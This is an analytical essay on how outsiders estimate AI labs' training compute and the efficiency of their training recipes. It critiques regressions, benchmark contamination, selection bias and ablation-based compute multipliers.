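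One of the estimates that failed was by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he explained what had gone wrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. His guess relied on prices, much like the example above. He now changed several assumptions at once:

| Assumption about Opus 4.x | Original guess | Revised guess |
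|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Chip utilization when serving users | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The total fell by a factor of four, although prices hadn't changed and are consistent with both estimates. Nesov couldn't tell from Anthropic's statement which assumption was wrong, so he had to spread the correction among them. He also lowered his forecast for a larger Anthropic model, which he expects in 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

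The statement is about "most" models, so it could be true without applying to the largest ones. In September and later, Anthropic released models in four sizes (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), and each model counts equally toward a majority. Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less and that Opus 5 may have. The statement doesn't cover the three unreleased internal models whose scores Anthropic published the same day, or Opus 4.5, which came out in 2025.

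Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its models, without saying which, so analysts can't use the statement to calculate a multiplier for Fable 5.2 or any other Claude. The statement does cast some doubt on projections of how common large runs have become. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP, and extrapolated to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If a leading lab mostly stayed below that threshold in 2026, the real number could be well short of 30.

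Mollick's 2025 correction was also downward, so outsiders have overestimated Claude's compute at least twice. That may not be true of other labs' models. A company has more reason to correct an overestimate, which makes its engineers look wasteful, than an underestimate, which makes them look efficient, so underestimates could be just as common and go uncorrected.

### How the error reaches the multiplier

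The multiplier is the gap in effective compute divided by the ratio of training compute, so an analyst who puts one lab's training compute at three times its true value will put its multiplier at a third of the correct value. The analyst can't detect the error from benchmark scores, because every way of dividing the gap between training compute and the multiplier fits the scores equally well.

Nesov's figures show that revising a compute estimate can change which lab appears to have the better methods. Suppose a rival's model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and performs exactly as well as one of the Opus 4 models. Under the old estimate for Opus, Anthropic used three times as much compute as the rival, so its methods were only a third as efficient. Under the new estimate, Anthropic used 27% less compute than the rival, so its methods were about 1.4 times as efficient.

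Compute estimates for both labs are often uncertain. Suppose an analyst calculates that one lab's recipe is 3 times as efficient as another's. If the errors in the two compute estimates are independent and symmetric on a log scale, their variances on that scale add, so the efficiency ratio is more uncertain than either estimate, even when the capability gap is known exactly.

| Uncertainty in the two compute estimates | Combined uncertainty | Range for the multiplier |
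|---|---|---|
| Both within a factor of 3 | factor of 4.7 | 0.6 to 14 |
| One within 3, the other within 10 | factor of 13 | 0.2 to 38 |
| Both within a factor of 10 | factor of 26 | 0.1 to 78 |

Every range includes 1, which would mean the recipes are equally good. So even two estimates at Epoch AI's "confident" level aren't enough to show that a threefold advantage is real.

Errors that affect both labs equally matter less. If analysts assume the same utilization for everyone and that figure is 50% too high, both compute estimates are 50% too high and the ratio is still correct. If outsiders had overestimated OpenAI's and Google's compute by the same factor as Anthropic's, the old comparisons of the labs' recipes could still be correct. Anthropic's statement therefore supports a higher multiplier for Anthropic only to the extent that the error was specific to Claude.

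### What the count leaves out

Even a correct total can be misleading, because analysts disagree about which kinds of training to count. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so the standard formula (6 × parameters × training tokens) captured nearly everything. Reinforcement learning has since made the formula less reliable as an estimate of the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

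Reinforcement learning compute is also harder to estimate. The model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then learns from some of them, which takes the usual six. To calculate the total, an outsider would need to know how much text the model generated, including the attempts the lab discarded, and labs rarely publish this. As backslashN notes, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, which rules out the possibility that Claude's pretraining was small and its reinforcement learning enormous.

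Compute used for reasoning training can also improve a model far more than the same amount used for pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 on its highest reasoning setting, assuming that o1 was built from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although o1 also reasoned for longer before each answer. The improvement came from where OpenAI used its compute, and a rival with the same total could have used it the same way. On a chart of scores against total compute, the gain would look like the result of a much better algorithm, which in a sense it was.

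Other work never appears in the total:

- Synthetic data takes compute to write. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied on it unusually heavily, generation took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI leaves this out of its estimates, while the EU's rules include it, so two correct counts of the same model can differ.
- A small model may learn from a larger one in the same company, as Meta's smaller Llama 4 models did. The usual count covers only the smaller model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a huge gain in efficiency until one adds the teacher.
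- Reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, need training of their own and then have to run on millions of answers.
- Failed and abandoned runs, along with experiments, belong to no released model.

The counted part can be a small share of a lab's compute spending. By a rough calculation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilization and costs $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A single run at the 10²⁶ limit would be less than 2% of that, though much of the spending went on serving users. 机器之心 points out that Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A low figure for the final run is therefore no evidence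 that Anthropic spent little on compute to gain its lead.

### Who has to disclose what

Voluntary disclosure has become rarer. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which university researchers score developers on 100 indicators, the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Training compute and training data, the two things an attribution most needs, were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

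EU law requires developers to disclose more, though mostly to regulators and not to the public. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and training time, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The authorities must keep it confidential. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

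The Act separately requires a public summary of training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The Commission's template asks for the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and a model trained on ten times as much text would all fall in the top band, so the summaries are of little use for estimating compute.

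An executive order by President Biden that relied on a compute threshold is no longer in force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to include the amount of compute. Most of the year's Claude models would fall below the threshold anyway. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of training data but accepts general ranges for its size.

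| Rule | What it requires | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training compute, training time, details of the model and data | EU and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Types and sources of data, with the amount in broad bands | Anyone |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and release reports, without training compute | Anyone |
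| California AB 2013 | General description of training datasets | Anyone |

Financial filings contain more information about compute than any of the public documents in the table, but they cover whole companies. Anthropic has also begun to publish measurements of how it allocates compute. These can help separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve users, but they don't give the size of an individual training run.

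Independent evaluators now see some evidence that the public can't. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had extensive access to internal evidence, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

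## Regressions across hundreds of models

A bad estimate of one model's training compute can decide a comparison between two models, but it matters less when there are hundreds. Regression fits one equation to all the models at once to estimate how much compute usually raises a score and which companies' models do better than their compute would predict. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether leading developers owe their position to compute or to proprietary methods, the "secret sauce" of the title.

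### The MIT equation

The three MIT researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Most scores came from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and scores for 87 more models, some of them closed, came from the exam creators' leaderboard. They calculated training compute with the standard formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

They first adjusted each score for lucky guesses and then converted it to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the adjusted score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. On this scale, performance rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The equation is

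ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

where c is training compute and β is the gain from a tenfold increase in it. The period effect δ is the same for all models released in the same part of the sample, and the developer effect ν is the same for all models from one company. The last term, ε, is whatever remains, which the researchers call the model effect.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. To turn any other effect into a compute multiplier M, they calculated how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

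M = 10^(effect / β)

Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407. Dividing this by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10 to that power is about 60. Microsoft's models therefore scored as well as small developers' models would with about 60 times as much compute.

Mertens and colleagues estimated multipliers for major developers ranging from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft, with Nvidia about level with Microsoft. They also found a 7.5-fold gain shared by the whole industry, all of it between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second. The third period's effect is slightly smaller than the second's (0.692 against 0.702), which is odd if labs were steadily finding and sharing better methods.

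Efficiency varied even more within companies than between them. After the researchers accounted for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Some of that spread is probably real, since companies experiment and build models for different purposes, but some must come from errors in the compute figures.

The meaning of the multipliers also depends on the comparison group. Just 211 base models account for 770 of the leaderboard's entries, because many are fine-tuned versions of the same model. The researchers gave each fine-tuned version the token count of its base model. A small developer's entry may therefore reflect mostly another company's pretraining, so DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3 isn't a comparison with small companies that trained their own models from scratch.

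### Why compute explains 32% and also 80–90%

Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models, the developer explains 14%, and model effects explain 47%. In the smaller samples of major developers' models, the developer's share reaches 34%. The researchers used Shapley averaging to divide the variation among compute, period and developer. But they also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) summarizes as performance "explained by scale alone."

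The 32% figure describes differences among models, so it depends on how much the models in the sample vary in compute and in everything else. The 80–90% figure describes the level that a single top model reached. It is compute's share of the total when the parts of the equation are added up for that model. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last.

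Compute's share of a model's capability level depends on the amount of compute from which one starts counting. The study doesn't state this starting point, but one can work it out from the published coefficients. For GPT-4.5, the non-compute parts are 0.69 for shared progress, 0.81 for OpenAI and about −0.47 for the model itself, or 1.03 in total. For compute's share to be 88%, its part must be about 7.5. At 0.789 per tenfold increase in compute, that means counting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same starting point reproduces the 77% share for Llama 2 70B.

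GPT-4.5's 88% therefore describes its advantage over a model trained with roughly a billionth of its compute. Measuring from a baseline of 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of Llama 2 70B's training run, would lower the share to 73%. If a rival had trained a weaker model with as much compute as GPT-4.5, compute would explain none of the gap between them. The 80–90% figure supports the claim that reaching the frontier requires a great deal of compute, but it can't be applied to the gap between two labs that both have it.

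### Ranking the labs

The developer effects are more useful for comparing labs, because dividing one company's multiplier by another's gives the relative efficiency of their recipes. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on smaller samples, including the 61 models from major developers that used the most compute. The table shows their coefficients as multipliers.

| Developer | Relative to small developers, all 809 models | Relative to Meta, all 809 models | Relative to Meta, 61 large models |
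|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 13 | 2.8 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2.2 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI's recipe is about twice as efficient as Meta's in the full sample and about 31 times as efficient among large models. DeepSeek's is half as efficient as Meta's in the full sample but seven times as efficient among large models. Microsoft's is nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI's in one sample and less than a third as efficient in the other.

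Much of the difference comes from the slope β, which is 0.789 in the full sample but only 0.467 among the large models. When compute raises scores less, matching a given advantage takes more of it. Matching an advantage of one unit of log-odds takes 19 times as much compute at the first slope and 139 times as much at the second. The flatter slope could mean that MMLU-Pro scores respond less to compute at large scales. It could also come from random errors in the compute figures, which make the estimated slope flatter than the true one. The figures for closed labs' large models are the least certain, and a larger sample would not remove this bias.

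Even in the full sample, the multipliers for the closed labs are very imprecise. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so its 95% range is about −0.55 to 2.16, which corresponds to a multiplier between 0.2 and 550. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. This evidence does not establish with confidence that any of the three had a better recipe than the small developers.

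The uncertainty in OpenAI's effect probably comes from the large gap in compute between its models and those of small developers. If OpenAI's typical model used 4,000 times as much compute as a small developer's, the researchers have to subtract the effect of 3.6 tenfold increases in compute to estimate what the recipe contributed. The estimated effect of each tenfold increase has a standard error of 0.192, and 3.6 × 0.192 is 0.69, about the whole standard error of OpenAI's effect. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic mostly avoids this problem because their models are closer in size, but that comparison relies on a small number of models with uncertain compute figures.

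### Two entries that change the result

The researchers took parameter and token counts for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models. They acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain. GPT-4.5 enters the regression at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later, so it may well be too high.

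The error matters because the study's account of frontier progress ends with GPT-4.5. The table below breaks down the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The first column has the published figures, the second assumes that GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute, and the third uses the coefficients for large models from major developers. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

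| Part of the rise | As published | With a tenth of the compute | With the large-model coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| The model itself | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the published version, compute accounts for more than the entire rise, and GPT-4.5 looks inefficient by OpenAI's standards. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of that compute, 0.79 log-odds would move from compute to the model's own effect, and most of the apparent inefficiency would disappear. If the compute figures for all of OpenAI's models were ten times too high, the error would be in the developer effect instead, and OpenAI's true multiplier would be about 100.

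Mertens and colleagues anticipated this objection and reran the analysis without the 16 models. Compute was still the largest contributor to frontier progress. But they overstated the compute of the best model in the rerun, DeepSeek-V3. They listed it at 10^25.8 FLOP because they used the model's total parameters in the formula instead of its active ones. The correct figure is about 10^24.5, or 18 times less.

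Compute contributes 1.5 log-odds to the rise from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 with the published figure, but about 0.5 with the correct figure and the same slope, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The corrected rerun therefore does not support the conclusion that compute was the main cause. It also suggests that DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3, the lowest of any major developer, is too low. The study's table has at least one other mistake, because the scores imply a total rise of 1.8, while the study prints 2.5 and its four parts add up to 1.2.

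Other checks are more reassuring. The results changed little with different ways of accounting for release dates or different versions of the log-odds formula. In a repeat of the analysis using MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute again had the largest share at the frontier, at about 75%, but the spread in efficiency among models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The paper's possible explanation is that some developers had worked specifically on mathematics. None of these checks would reveal a mistake in the compute figures, since they all use the same ones.

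### When compute and methods go together

Even with correct figures, cause and effect would be hard to separate, because labs may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how this can distort the regression in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024). The 2024 paper related pretraining loss to model size, the amount of training data and the date. It assumed that methods improve at a steady rate and are equally good everywhere at any given time.

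Whitfill added a term for how much better or worse a lab's methods are than the average for that year. In a simplified version that ignores model size, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − g(Y − Y₀) − βε

where L is loss, D is the amount of data, Y is the year and ε is the lab's hidden advantage. B is a constant, and g measures the yearly improvement in methods. The regression leaves out ε. If labs with more data also tend to have better methods, loss falls for both reasons as D rises, and the regression attributes all of it to data. The estimate of β comes out too high, and the rate of progress in methods, g/β, comes out too low. If labs with more data tend to have worse methods, both errors are reversed.

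In Whitfill's formula, the error in β depends on how much efficiency rises with data. If labs with ten times as much data are typically twice as efficient, the estimate of β is 30% too high. Suppose, for example, that a lab uses 100 times as much compute as its rival and scores 2 log-odds higher. With the MIT slope of 0.789, compute explains 1.58 of the gap, and the remaining 0.42 corresponds to a multiplier of 3.4 for the lab. If that slope were 30% too high, the true slope would be 0.61, compute would explain 1.21 of the gap, and the lab's multiplier would be about 20.

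The direction of the bias is unclear. Whitfill notes that a lab able to assemble a huge dataset may also be good at designing algorithms, and that a lab may scale up after small experiments go well. But a lab with better methods may not need to scale as much. In his hypothetical example, Anthropic can beat xAI with modest amounts of data and so has no reason to use more. Epoch AI adds that a shortage of compute pushes labs to be efficient and to try risky ideas, while a failed experiment costs more for a lab with enormous training runs.

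To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated data with a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when hidden quality and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on his assumption about how much labs differ.

Some evidence also comes from real models. β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and Besiroglu's regression. Taken at face value, the difference means their 2024 paper overstated progress ninefold. Whitfill calls that a first-pass argument, and the paper attributed the difference to the scale of its models. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, nevertheless accepted the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calling it "potentially quite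 a devastating rebuttal."

The MIT regression is less exposed because its developer effects absorb lasting differences among ten named companies. But it divides all other developers into three groups by size and gives each company a single effect for two and a half years. If a company's methods improved faster than the industry's while its training runs grew, the regression would attribute some of the improvement to compute. Mertens and colleagues didn't have enough models to let the developer effects change over time.

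Whitfill's preferred solution is to run experiments. The alternative is to find something that changes a lab's compute without affecting its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, although a long delay would also slow the lab's research.

### Training for the test

A developer can also appear more efficient by including material relevant to a benchmark's task in pretraining, such as many multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. This differs from cheating, in which a model learns the actual test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the effects of training on task-relevant material. They argue that one model family may seem better than another only because it had more of this training.

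To correct for the difference, they gave every model the same task-specific training before testing it. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, newer models had appeared to use compute more efficiently than older ones. After the correction, old and new models followed the same scaling law.

That result makes the 7.5-fold shared gain in the MIT study look less like progress in general methods. A one-time change in labs' training data could also explain why the gain appeared all at once and then stopped growing. The same doubt applies to the developer effects, since some companies may have prepared their models more than others.

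Microsoft is the clearest case. It trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, some of it written to resemble textbooks, which is good preparation for an academic exam. Its multiplier of 60.5 could reflect data that makes a model better at everything or just happens to suit MMLU-Pro. It could also reflect the uncounted compute that other models used to write the synthetic text. The regression can't separate these explanations. Nvidia's high multiplier has a similar weakness. Nvidia made one of its entries, Minitron 4B, by shrinking a larger model and training it further, and the figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the further training.

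A lab can tailor its training data to benchmarks by selecting from existing text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A simple classifier learns to recognize the top tenth, then scores the whole collection, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the text. A model trained on this text scores better on the chosen benchmarks. In a regression, the gain would look like the result of a better recipe, which in a sense it is.

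Correcting for preparation is harder on reasoning tasks. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the same model's scores can vary widely depending on which reasoning dataset testers use for the extra training. Suitable data may not exist, either. MMLU's training set focuses on reading comprehension, while the exam tests general knowledge. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

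Models sometimes memorize the benchmarks used to test them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent Chinese base models (models before post-training) on 20 benchmarks, letting them keep writing after they answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, complete with answers. It did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in one case copied a typo. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

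The correction is deliberately harsh, since a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly anyway, but it is large enough to reverse a comparison of recipes. A drop from 85.2% to 68.6% is about 1 log-odds, which would be roughly a 17-fold multiplier at the MIT slope.

The researchers found leaks of only 0.4% of MMLU-Pro's questions in ERNIE and none in the other three models. These models are all newer than the MIT sample, but the result gives some reason to think that outright copying doesn't explain Microsoft's 60.5. It doesn't show whether broader preparation for the exam contributed.

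*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Moonshot model that trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points on the Intelligence Index. Its success rate fell from 83.8% on 89 coding tasks to 68.0% on versions of them with slightly different requirements. The success rate of the only other model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fell by 13.3 points. If Fable's scores would fall less than Kimi's, the real gap between the two is wider than the gap on the index.

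### A scale built from many benchmarks

Using many benchmarks makes it harder for a lab to gain an advantage by preparing for one of them. This is part of the appeal of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is a rescaled version of the measure that Ho and colleagues built from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken all the tests, so they estimated capability and difficulty together, with the equation

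score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4 (at 1.60) would score about 23% and GPT-5 (at 2.65) about 88%.

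A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The scale needs a fixed point, so the researchers set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its α to 1. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so errors in compute estimates can't affect the capability scores.

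A single capability index hides differences in what labs concentrate on. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse. The measured gap between Anthropic and Google therefore depends partly on how many coding and image benchmarks the index includes.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that labs had optimized for particular tests. They compared capability estimates from benchmarks that major labs publicize with estimates from benchmarks that they don't. The publicized benchmarks put models 0.12 units higher on average, about two and a half months of progress at the frontier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. At their average slope, it would correspond to a factor of 2 in compute. An average over all models also can't rule out that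 one lab optimized for tests much more than another.

### One slope or many

To estimate the quality of a recipe from capability, Ho and colleagues assumed that tenfold compute adds the same amount of capability for every lab, but they let each model have its own level of efficiency. For example, GPT-5 scored 0.14 units higher than Grok 4, which at the average slope of 0.168 is equivalent to e^(0.14/0.168), or 2.3, times as much compute. GPT-5 also used about a fifth of the training compute, if the estimates are right, so OpenAI's recipe was about 11 or 12 times as efficient. With the slopes of the individual Llama families, the result ranges from 10 to 16 times.

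The researchers assume that all labs have equally good methods only in an alternative calculation, a regression of capability on compute and release date with no term for the developer. It gives a 20-fold yearly gain in efficiency, compared with about 6-fold from the main method. They used it as a rough check and note that it is hard to tell whether compute or methods caused the gain, because the two improved together.

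The shared slope is a stronger assumption for comparing labs. The slope was estimated from 12 Llama models, and nobody outside OpenAI or xAI knows whether their models respond to compute in the same way. When Ho and colleagues fitted a single line through every model with a compute estimate, they got a steeper slope of 0.22, as they expected, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

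Another approach is to fit a separate line for each family of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) condensed many benchmark scores into a few underlying measures of capability. Within a family, these measures rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then chose one family as the reference and calculated how much compute it would need to match any other model. That amount is the other model's effective compute.

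Fitting a separate line for each model family requires several models of different sizes that share a recipe. *Sloth* (2024), which proposes its own scaling law for predicting scores across families, notes that such fits often rely on only three to five models. Fitting one line to all models avoids this problem but hides differences between labs. The MIT regression is a compromise, with one slope for all developers and a different intercept for each. Researchers rarely face this choice with closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the training compute of any model in a family.

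### Which models to include

The results also depend on which models are in the sample. In the MIT study, the least compute that any major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period. When the researchers included small developers, it fell 8,000-fold.

MIRI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year has a similar weakness. For a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, MIRI found the models that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The lower figure is the median of the resulting rates, and the higher one is a weighted average. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some lines were fitted to only two or three models.

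One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were largely responsible for the result. Both are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them would look like breakthroughs. When the analyst excluded the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause.

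The concern behind the objection is still valid, because a difference between two labs, or an error in the compute estimates, can be mistaken for industry-wide progress. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. This is the same problem as with Grok 4 and GPT-5. The sample also omits closed models without a reliable compute estimate, such as o1. If o1 matched Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, including it would have made the line for that score less steep.

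It is also difficult to decide whether to include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute the models used while answering. Adding them back barely changed the shares of variation, but progress at the frontier then appeared to depend less on training compute. The sample also ends in March 2025, so it offers little evidence about the reasoning models that have led the field since.

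*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses regressions to study part of what the MIT data lack. It relates the number of tokens a model needs to solve a task to the model's generation and the task's difficulty, with a separate baseline for each task. This can show whether newer models need fewer tokens to solve the same problems. To divide a capability gap between labs into its causes, a researcher would have to combine such a measure with data on training compute and on which lab developed each model.

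Ho and colleagues included reasoning models, which made every advance in their frontier between October 2024 and the end of their data. But their equation has no term for the compute a model uses while answering. If GPT-5 reasoned for longer than Grok 4 on the same questions, some of its 11- or 12-fold advantage came from the extra time rather than from how OpenAI trained it.

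## Experiments that retrain models with one ingredient changed

In a retraining experiment, the researcher sets the compute, algorithms and data. A regression has to use whatever models the labs chose to train, and labs usually change all three together. If two retrained models differ only in their optimizer and one performs better, the optimizer is the cause. The researcher also knows the training compute, and one lab's hidden advantages can't distort the result.

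To explain a gap between two labs this way, a researcher would train four models with equal compute, pairing each lab's algorithms with each lab's data. The labs keep their algorithms and data secret, so outsiders instead test published methods and datasets on models small enough for a university to afford.

### From an ablation to a multiplier

An ablation removes or swaps one ingredient of a training recipe and holds the rest fixed. The ingredient's compute multiplier is the ratio of the compute that the two versions need to reach the same performance.

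*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extends this definition to ingredients whose value changes with scale. It defines a function f(C) such that the new method with C / f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C operations. One comparison is enough if f is constant, but otherwise researchers have to train both versions at several sizes to see how f changes.

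Most ablations measure performance by pretraining loss, which responds smoothly to small changes. But loss can miss real differences between models. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) tested training with 4-bit numbers, which take less compute to process than the usual 16-bit ones. At equal loss, models trained in one 4-bit format had to see a rare fact about 1.25 times as often to learn it. Loss is also a poor way to compare datasets, because simple text is easier to predict whether or not it teaches the model anything useful. Experiments on data therefore usually rely on benchmarks, which are noisier and favor some kinds of text over others.

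### The Transformer and the small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and Besiroglu's regression had attributed to algorithms. They replaced modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones, adjusting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for each version. The table shows how much compute each modern component saved.

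| Component | Older version | Newer version | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalization, which keeps internal values in a workable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

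The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their individual gains. Reverting the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a recipe built around its replacement than it did in its original setting. The size of the effect is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined factor of 2.7. Still, anyone who multiplies together the gains listed in a lab's technical report will probably overestimate how good the whole recipe is.

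The change from the LSTM to the Transformer was much larger. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each with the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. At the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. (The first version of the paper, whose runs Epoch AI puts at 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, gave 6.3 and 26.)

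To keep up with a Transformer, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the ratio of their exponents, 0.093 / 0.067, or 1.39. Each time the Transformer gets ten times the compute, the LSTM needs 24 times its previous compute, so the multiplier increases 2.4-fold. By contrast, the modern Transformer and one with the older components had almost the same exponent, so the small improvements gave about the same advantage at every size tested.

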